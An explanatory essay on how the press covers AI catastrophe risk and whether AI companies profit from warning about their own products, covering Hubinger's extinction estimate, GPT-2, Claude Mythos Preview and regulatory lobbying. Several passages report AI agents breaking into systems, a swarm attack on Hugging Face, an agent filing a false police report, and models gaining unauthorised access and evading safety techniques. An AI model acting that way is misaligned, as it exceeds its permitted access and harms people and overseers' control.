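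The researchers also compared 7,893 articles from American outlets with different political leanings. Right-wing outlets were the most likely to write about discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 24.9% at left-wing outlets. But the two groups covered different kinds of problems. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about Porscha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant.

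In articles about unsafe AI systems, right-wing outlets focused on the possibility of AI annihilating humanity or taking control of civilisation, while left-wing outlets focused on unreliable systems with weak guardrails. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this difference with examples but don't count how often each kind of story appeared. The right-wing group contained only about 460 articles, so a few websites that published heavily could have had a large effect on its results.

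### Why coverage looks both too favourable and too alarming

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from when they were done. Most of the research in Nielsen's review predates the boom in generative AI, when many stories were about companies' plans and products. In a 2024 study of how ChatGPT changed the media's narratives about AI, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund found that coverage became more negative once the boom began. Weiss-Blatt cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, which found that just 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses. That study covered only headlines, where editors put the most dramatic part of a story, while Brennen looked at the sources and origins of whole articles.

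Coverage also varies widely between regions. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article in a few keywords and to rate the article as positive, neutral or negative. North American journalists were more likely to tell stories about risk, greed and exploitation, and less likely to tell stories about progress, prosperity and cooperation. About 33% of their articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

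American newspapers were gloomier about AI than Indian ones, but two-thirds of the American articles were positive or neutral. The gloomy articles were not necessarily about extinction, because Piper and Pearman's list of cautionary keywords includes privacy, fairness and trust. A story about a hospital that protects its patients' data could count as cautionary.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to a general negativity in North American news. To test this, they added 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI and found that 41% of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than among the articles about AI. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere, but this gap fell to 5.0 points once the researchers accounted for how negative the articles were.

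Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The comparison articles were leftovers from a search for "AI", and some came up only because of phrases like "Air India", so they are not a fair sample of other news. The instructions printed in the study also told the models to judge how a story represents AI, which is an odd question for a story on another subject. Finally, a cautionary moral can make a story read as negative, so adjusting for negativity may remove some of the caution the researchers were trying to explain.

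Finally, the mix of stories a newspaper publishes can differ from the mix its readers see. Suppose a newspaper runs nine hopeful stories about AI and one about the end of the world, and the frightening story gets five times as many readers as each of the others, the ratio Rose reported at The Guardian. The frightening story makes up 10% of the coverage but gets 5 of every 14 reads, or about 36%. A researcher who only counted articles would call this coverage favourable and underestimate how much alarming material people read.

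### Complaints about panic and complacency

Weiss-Blatt thinks the press helped spread panic after ChatGPT's release. She points to *Time*'s June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and to a headline about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator". She also accuses journalists of leaving out who is behind the warnings. Many come from rationalism, a movement that tries to improve how people reason, and effective altruism, an overlapping movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Some of their leading members saw advanced AI as an existential risk long before the public did, and their donors have paid for much of the research on that risk.

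Weiss-Blatt asks news organisations to explain who is giving a warning, what ideas influenced them and who funds their work. She wants less language that gives AI human motives, fewer stories that present only utopia or apocalypse, and more attention to people who offer evidence. This is good advice, and it applies equally to reassurance from people who sell AI. But knowing where a warning came from doesn't tell readers whether it is true, and Weiss-Blatt mostly asserts that the movements' scenarios are "riddled with holes" without examining them. Karen Hao, one of the reporters she interviewed, thought the long-term worries grew out of real short-term ones.

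CNN's media newsletter made nearly the opposite complaint in May 2023. It argued that news organisations treated the extinction statement, signed by hundreds of experts, as "just another headline", and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. It compared this with the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when newsrooms reported on the spreading virus without conveying how serious it was.

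Whether the press underplayed the extinction statement depends on whether the warning was well founded, which CNN more or less assumed. The statement offered no evidence, so an editor who gave it one article wasn't obviously negligent. CNN also didn't count how many homepages left it out.

These complaints can be reconciled. Weiss-Blatt objects mainly to framing, because she thinks journalists present AI as a science-fiction menace. CNN objected to agenda-setting, because it thought they gave the menace too little space. A news organisation could deserve both criticisms if it wrote a terrifying headline about extinction and then placed the story far down the page.

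### How the press reported a 10% chance of extinction

Hubinger's reply to Coxon on 8 September 2026 was difficult for journalists to report well. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, introducing the figure with "I personally think". Readers needed to know that this was one man's judgement, that he hadn't explained how he arrived at it and that other experts disagreed.

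The BBC was careful in reporting Anthropic researcher Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". It attributed the figure to what he "believes" and pointed out that he hadn't explained how AI would do this. It also quoted Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, who was shocked by the posts and suspected that some of this was "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock-market debuts. Her comments gave readers a reason to doubt the motive, but nobody in the report challenged the odds. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) preserves the original headline, and GDN Online carried text that closely matches the BBC's report.

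Sky News began its report with "There is a more than 10% chance" and named the source only at the end of the sentence, according to the copy published by Gaydio, a British radio station. Fox Business also left "personally" out of the headline and opening of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, but quoted Hubinger's full wording further down. CBS News used a similar headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The verb "says" makes the estimate sound like a result the researcher is reporting, while "believes" makes it clear that it is an opinion.

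Axios did the most to explain what the number meant. It said that inside an AI company, a "p(doom)" (probability of doom) of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", whereas almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. It also listed other people's figures. The figures are estimates of different things, but look like independent measurements of the same risk when set side by side. Hubinger's estimate covered human extinction within ten years, Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% covered extinction with no time limit, and Dario Amodei's 25% was the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive.

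| Report | Presented as Hubinger's own judgement | How he reached it | Who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC text, in GDN Online | Yes, "he believes" | Not explained, but noted that he didn't describe how extinction would happen | Hall suspected marketing; nobody disputed the odds |
| Sky News text, in Gaydio | Attributed to him, but not as a personal view | Not explained; described his fear of self-improving AI | Nobody |
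| Fox Business | Only in the body of the article | Not explained; quoted his fear of self-improving AI | Nobody |
| Axios | Yes, "in his view" | Explained what such odds mean inside AI companies | Mentioned people who saw a gaffe or marketing; quoted no expert who disputed the odds |

None of the four quoted an expert who thought the risk was much lower. Such experts were easy to find, since Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had not signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Reporters were writing quickly about posts on X, and calling someone for a second opinion would have taken longer than copying a quotation.

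Fortune (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) avoided the problem by quoting Hubinger's own words, including "personally", in longer stories about Coxon. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) avoided it by leaving out Hubinger's number, and wrote that "some" people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by 2030, which was more cautious than Coxon's own wording. But the report also left out Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

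### Whether anyone should report such odds

Several writers thought the number should never have been treated as a statistic. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of successfully predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thought the figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that people who can't keep track of all the complications can always make up a number.

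They are right that the figure can't be checked in the usual way. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can count how often it rained, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Hubinger's job gives him a good understanding of how AI systems go wrong, but he has no track record of predicting extinction.

Leaving out the number has a drawback too, because a statement that AI "could" kill everyone is compatible with a chance of one in a million or one in two. Hubinger's figure showed readers that he considered the danger large and gave people who disagreed something definite to dispute. An honest opening sentence would not have been much longer than the ones newspapers printed: "The head of alignment science at Anthropic guesses that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, though he gave no calculation and many experts disagree."

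### How the number changed as people repeated it

Outlets in other countries repeated the BBC's wording. Nairobi Law Monthly in Kenya published almost the same opening sentence. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) did too, but its subheading dropped "he believes" and stated that "there is" a greater than 10% chance. The technology site tbreak based its story on The Verge's report of what Hubinger had posted on X.

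ZeroLive, an automated news site for small investors, published a version titled *Anthropic safety researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. It credits Bloomberg, but much of the text matches the BBC's, except that "he believes" is missing. It also gives Hubinger's post 9.6 million views, while the text in GDN Online gives more than 10 million. ZeroLive may therefore have copied an early version of the BBC's story, before the BBC added "he believes". Below the story, ZeroLive advised its readers to "monitor price volume action at market open".

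Some coverage also changed the claim itself. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and the summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's estimate. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the number to Coxon instead of Hubinger and moved the deadline about six years earlier, although the article correctly credits Hubinger. In a television interview carried by TPT, the presenter Geoff Bennett also seemed to attribute the "roughly 10 percent" to Coxon, but he made clear that the estimate concerned a theoretical chain of events with a much more capable future system, not a murderous chatbot.

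The date was easy to get wrong because Coxon's "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger's "within the next decade" sound alike, but the first means 2030 and the second means 2036. Anyone who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's odds produced a more frightening claim that neither of them had made. Even Shendruk, who warned her readers not to trust the number, wrote that it referred to 2030.

Repetition can also make a single opinion look like several. One News Page's *Anthropic Researcher Warns of AI Existential Risk* (2026) labelled the story "2-source coverage" because the BBC and Sky had both reported it, but they were reporting the same post by Hubinger. According to Sky, the former British minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments the next day in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that called for an international treaty on AI.

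### How social media rewards the strongest version

Blunt language helps a post compete for attention on social media. A few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the company's blog that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he feared no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He was more senior than Coxon or Hubinger, which arguably made his warning more newsworthy. But he gave no odds and didn't write that AI could kill everyone. Sky mentioned him near the end of its report about Hubinger, and Forlini gave him one sentence.

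Pachocki's wording may not be the only reason. Coxon had resigned, which made a better story, and he and Hubinger had posted on X, where readers can easily share an alarming sentence. Forlini thinks it also helped that Coxon sounded certain. Coxon's message reached her group chat with other reporters, none of whom cover technology, and an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

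Critics of an alarming claim can make it sound more alarming. Cal Newport, who writes about technology, found the replies by Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks more shocking than Coxon's resignation. The title of Newport's article accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. Hubinger had described a danger he hoped to prevent, but the title made it sound like something Anthropic intended. Readers who shared the article to criticise Anthropic would also have spread a more extreme version of the warning.

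### What readers made of it

A content analysis is a study of what news organisations published. It can show that articles mentioned risk more often than progress, but not whether readers noticed the emphasis, believed the articles or changed their minds. Someone who saw the headline about a 10% chance of extinction might have been terrified by it or dismissed it as advertising. If worry about AI rises along with negative coverage, the coverage could be causing the worry, or journalists could be responding to worries people already have.

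Researchers have done little to connect news coverage of AI with public attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, while only 3.2%, or about eight studies, analysed news media. Another 12.4% used survey experiments, which can test how people react to a particular article, but most of the studies were about AI in general or uses such as healthcare and policing. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence.

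The large studies of news coverage also end in autumn 2024, so they miss the summer of 2026, when journalists could report on actual break-ins by AI agents as well as forecasts. Given those break-ins, an increase in alarming coverage since 2024 would not by itself show that the press had become more sensational.

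## What AI companies gain and lose by warning about their own products

Wendy Hall, a UN adviser, suspected that the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026 were partly "PR and marketing". This reflects a common theory that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it helps them. Investors and customers might take danger as a sign of power, frightened governments might pass rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, and a reputation for caution might attract staff and buyers. Each explanation predicts different behaviour, and the companies' behaviour fits some much better than others.

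### Danger as a sign of power

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives a careful version of the theory in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Jacob Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, he argues, so companies need people to use it for almost everything. A technology that could wipe out civilisation, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". He adds that the 2023 pause letter contained much the same warning, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment arrived.

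The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also argues that stories about rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. He doesn't trust what the industry says about where its technology is heading, and thinks the environmental damage the companies cause is the greater threat.

Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it, so he isn't accusing Coxon of lying and could be right even if Coxon is sincere. But his claim needs evidence that warnings raise sales or investment. The money that followed the pause letter is poor evidence, because ChatGPT's success would have attracted investors anyway. Serazio's own research points the other way. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In their advertisements, companies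 seem to promise help with everyday tasks and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

Investors are a more plausible audience. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Quartz said also worked as a "positioning statement". Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times. He meant it to describe a threat, but it also describes a service that many businesses would like to pay for.

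If danger impressed investors, companies that warn about it should raise money more easily than similar companies that don't, but there are examples on both sides. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, promised to build superintelligence safely and raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. But the French company Mistral, whose chief executive has compared talk of human-level AI to religion, raised €1.7 billion in 2025. The timing of warnings is also weak evidence, because leading AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning comes shortly before a funding round.

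A warning can also scare investors away, because a government that believes the warning may restrict the product. Suppose a company would be worth $1 trillion if it could operate freely and nothing if a government shut it down. If investors put the chance of a shutdown at 1%, they would value the company at $990 billion. Now suppose a frightening announcement convinces them that the technology is 5% more valuable than they thought. If the announcement also raises the chance of a shutdown to 3%, the company's value rises to about $1,019 billion. If the chance rises to 7%, its value falls to about $977 billion. Warnings therefore benefit a company most when investors don't expect governments to act on them. Investors were probably less likely to expect government action in 2023 than in the autumn of 2026.

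### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

AI companies have sometimes warned about a particular model and restricted access to it. These warnings are easier to judge than warnings about the distant future, because outsiders can later find out what the model could do.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. The company published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought its model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself was more tentative, calling the decision an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the paper on GPT-2.

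Some researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions, and in November it published the full model. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing time.

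OpenAI got publicity from holding GPT-2 back. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But OpenAI had also shown that a larger model trained on more text could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, which would have interested Microsoft even without a warning. OpenAI earned nothing directly from withholding the model. It later gave GPT-2 away, and first sold access to a language model, GPT-3, in 2020.

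OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, since no wave of misuse followed once anyone could download it. But it was right about the kind of misuse to expect. In May 2024 it reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its much stronger models to write posts and articles. None of the campaigns seemed to have reached many more people by using them.

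### Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on HAWK

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not immediately offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

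According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them with weaker safeguards.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was describing things its model had already done. Outsiders soon tested some of these claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could spot several of the same software flaws when given the relevant piece of code. This fairly challenged the idea that only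 Mythos could do such work, but AISLE had already done a large part of the job for the smaller models by finding the right few lines among millions.

The attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, came in July. Digital signatures prove that a message comes from its claimed sender. HAWK's designers built it to resist future quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become an American standard. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, halving would reduce an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of more than 18 billion billion. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

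The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and PostQuantum.com reported that its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published its findings. The designers had every reason to defend their work, so their withdrawal is better evidence than Anthropic's own account. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery endangered no one. It also doesn't prove Anthropic's April claims about software flaws, since breaking a signature scheme is a different skill. But after the withdrawal, it is very hard to argue that Anthropic made up the model's abilities for attention.

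Anthropic still benefited from the restricted release. Some of the world's largest companies tried its strongest model, and the June expansion came around the time it confidentially submitted its first papers for a share offering. Anthropic may also have given up less than it appeared by holding the model back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the company later admitted it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, so it might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. The partners gained too, because they could fix flaws before criminals found them. A warning can be good publicity because it is accurate, and someone who judged GPT-2 and Mythos Preview only by their release-day headlines would see little difference between them.

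### Do the companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit its established firms. One way to do this is to ask for rules that cost every company about the same amount. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might gladly accept the expense if it removes a competitor. But this doesn't work if the rule applies only to the largest developers, because the start-up then pays nothing.

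The accusation became popular after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new government agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also said the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify.

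That October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made the best-known accusation. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. Geoffrey Hinton answered that his own departure from Google didn't fit this theory. Ng has his own interests because he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, but he could still be right about licensing.

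If Ng is right, the leading companies should support strict rules when a bill comes up, especially if it would burden open-source developers. One test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

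OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Anthropic first asked Wiener to weaken it, in particular by removing the state's power to enforce safety rules before any harm occurred. After he amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might also be dangerous.

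Ng and many open-source developers also opposed SB 1047. They feared that Meta would stop publishing models if it could be liable for what other people did with them, which would hurt small companies that built on Meta's work even though the bill exempted them. This is a reasonable argument about the bill's effects. But most of the largest companies didn't support the bill, which suggests that they weren't trying to use the law against open source.

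OpenAI's record looks more like an attempt to avoid binding rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken their planned AI law, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous", although two years earlier he had proposed a licence that the government could revoke. He turned against strict regulation as it came closer, though he may have changed his mind for another reason, perhaps because he had become more worried about Chinese competition.

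Regulatory capture can also take the form of an established company asking for a weak national law that cancels stronger state laws. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not have required the people evaluating models to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

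The leaked bill is easier to reconcile with a company that wants some regulation but would like to limit how much it has to obey than with one that spreads fear to get strict rules. A month later, Amodei proposed a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A good test of his sincerity is whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask Congress for the same measures.

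### A reputation for caution

AI companies benefit most clearly from warnings when the warnings make them seem responsible. Some researchers will then probably choose a cautious company over its rivals, and some customers will probably prefer its products. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and thinks a similar effect sometimes works on customers and the media.

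Anthropic's critics describe the same benefit less kindly. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that when the founders left OpenAI in 2021 and promised to put safety first, leading figures in the safety community urged engineers to apply and allied billionaires invested. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that dozens of people who would refuse to make models more powerful at OpenAI or Google DeepMind do that work at Anthropic. He thinks they are mistaken because, in his view, Anthropic's participation in the race makes a catastrophe more likely and would bring it about sooner.

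It's less clear that caution attracts customers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and describes AI's enormous risk and potential together as "Anthropic's main selling point". This makes commercial sense, since a bank that gives AI agents access to its files would want them to act safely. But Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety work were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus.

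A company can earn a reputation for caution by being careful or only by sounding careful. Recruits who join for safety can see the company from the inside, and some of them will complain in public if they feel misled. This gives the company a financial reason to do at least some of what it promises. But the company also has a reason to warn about AI in general while saying little about its own failures, so reports on its own mistakes are more informative than essays about the future. Anthropic has published some reports of this kind. Mills notes that it told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, and that in one case a model had viewed someone's personal information.

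### People who warn and have nothing to sell

The marketing theory only explains warnings from people who can profit from selling AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Hinton may have other motives, such as fame or research funding, but none of them gains when Anthropic sells a subscription.

Fear of AI is also older than the companies. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The blogger Sean Goedecke, who has spent his adult life on the fringes of the rationalist movement, describes a belief among AI researchers that a well-designed superintelligence would be like a god and a badly designed one like a devil. People who believe this and think they can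 build the good version have a strong reason to hurry. That would explain why they keep working on AI even if their fear of it is sincere.

Altman and Amodei wrote about the danger of AI before they ran large companies, which shows that marketers didn't invent the fear. But a sincere belief from 2015 can still be useful to a company in 2026, and once they ran those companies, they could decide when to talk about the danger and how strongly. Their earlier writing doesn't explain why a company publishes a particular warning when it does.

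Companies can also profit from making AI sound safer than it is. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Amodei seemed to believe that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would lose a lot of money if governments slowed those companies down.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The marketing theory had its hardest test in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI development since about that summer, and that OpenAI's agents had worked together as a swarm in the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

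He proposed a plan with three steps:

- **Evaluators inside companies:** outside experts would get the kind of access that employees have, check that each company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies:** AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
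- **Global coordination:** the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries, including ways to verify them.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compared doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026, researchers could learn a great deal in an extra year or two.

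Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf didn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should have so much power.

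The leading AI company has a reason to favor a slowdown, because it would make it harder for rivals to overtake it. On that theory, the companies behind should have objected, but they didn't. However, agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice. The companies might also all save money by slowing down together, since each spends huge sums mainly to keep up with the others. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Because the plan is designed to require so little sacrifice, companies' support for it is not much evidence of their sincerity.

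Anthropic's later actions are more useful evidence. It has started working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay. But it also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after he called for a slowdown, as The Straits Times reported, and told investors that a continuous series of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Neither the release nor the statement to investors contradicts the essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. Still, Anthropic has kept its promise to let others check its work without promising anything that would let its rivals get ahead.

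### Two lawsuits over the warnings

The endorsements led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the public statements of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement among competitors that would leave subscribers with worse products for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter in which senior staff of several companies asked for government support in pacing AI development.

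The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had seen the problem coming and written that the government should mediate such talks between companies, or at least allow them. Even the plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, repeated the warning, telling reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

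The second lawsuit came on 12 November, when four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the summer's incidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, these included an agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that submitted a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

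The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them. They write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and the practices they consider unlawful include developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

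One group of plaintiffs is suing the companies because they agreed to slow down, and another because they haven't stopped. Neither group has won anything so far, so the main cost is legal fees. But executives now know that lawyers may quote their next warning in court. Those who keep giving warnings take a larger risk than Altman did in 2023, so their warnings are somewhat better evidence that they mean what they say.

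### What Anthropic told its investors

Company founders can speak more freely in an essay than in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, because investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. After Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, journalists wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would address the possible end of the world in a prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock draft with "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The State of AI, a small news site, expected the lawyers to describe catastrophe in ordinary business language about regulation, reputation and liability.

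In the prospectus it published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged this concern among its own staff. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. But it often described such dangers as risks to its own business. In a passage Ortutay quotes, for example, Anthropic warned that a serious accident with anyone's AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

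Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk section had 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. The length proves little about sincerity, because companies list every danger they can think of to make it harder for investors who have read the warnings to sue later. Anthropic's staff had also just told millions of people that AI might kill everyone, so leaving that risk out would have been reckless.

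In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company's prospectus played down the danger of AI. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company and understated how much the company would give up for safety. He had made a similar complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, about the Amodei essay that Quartz read as positioning. In his reading, Amodei was telling people to take the danger seriously, but not so seriously that they demanded anything too expensive.

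Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company spoke more calmly about extinction to investors than its staff had to the public. Cautious lawyers might explain this as well as any strategy. Still, it is a problem for the theory that talk of extinction is mainly a way to raise capital, because the prospectus would have been the best place for such talk if Anthropic thought it impressed investors.

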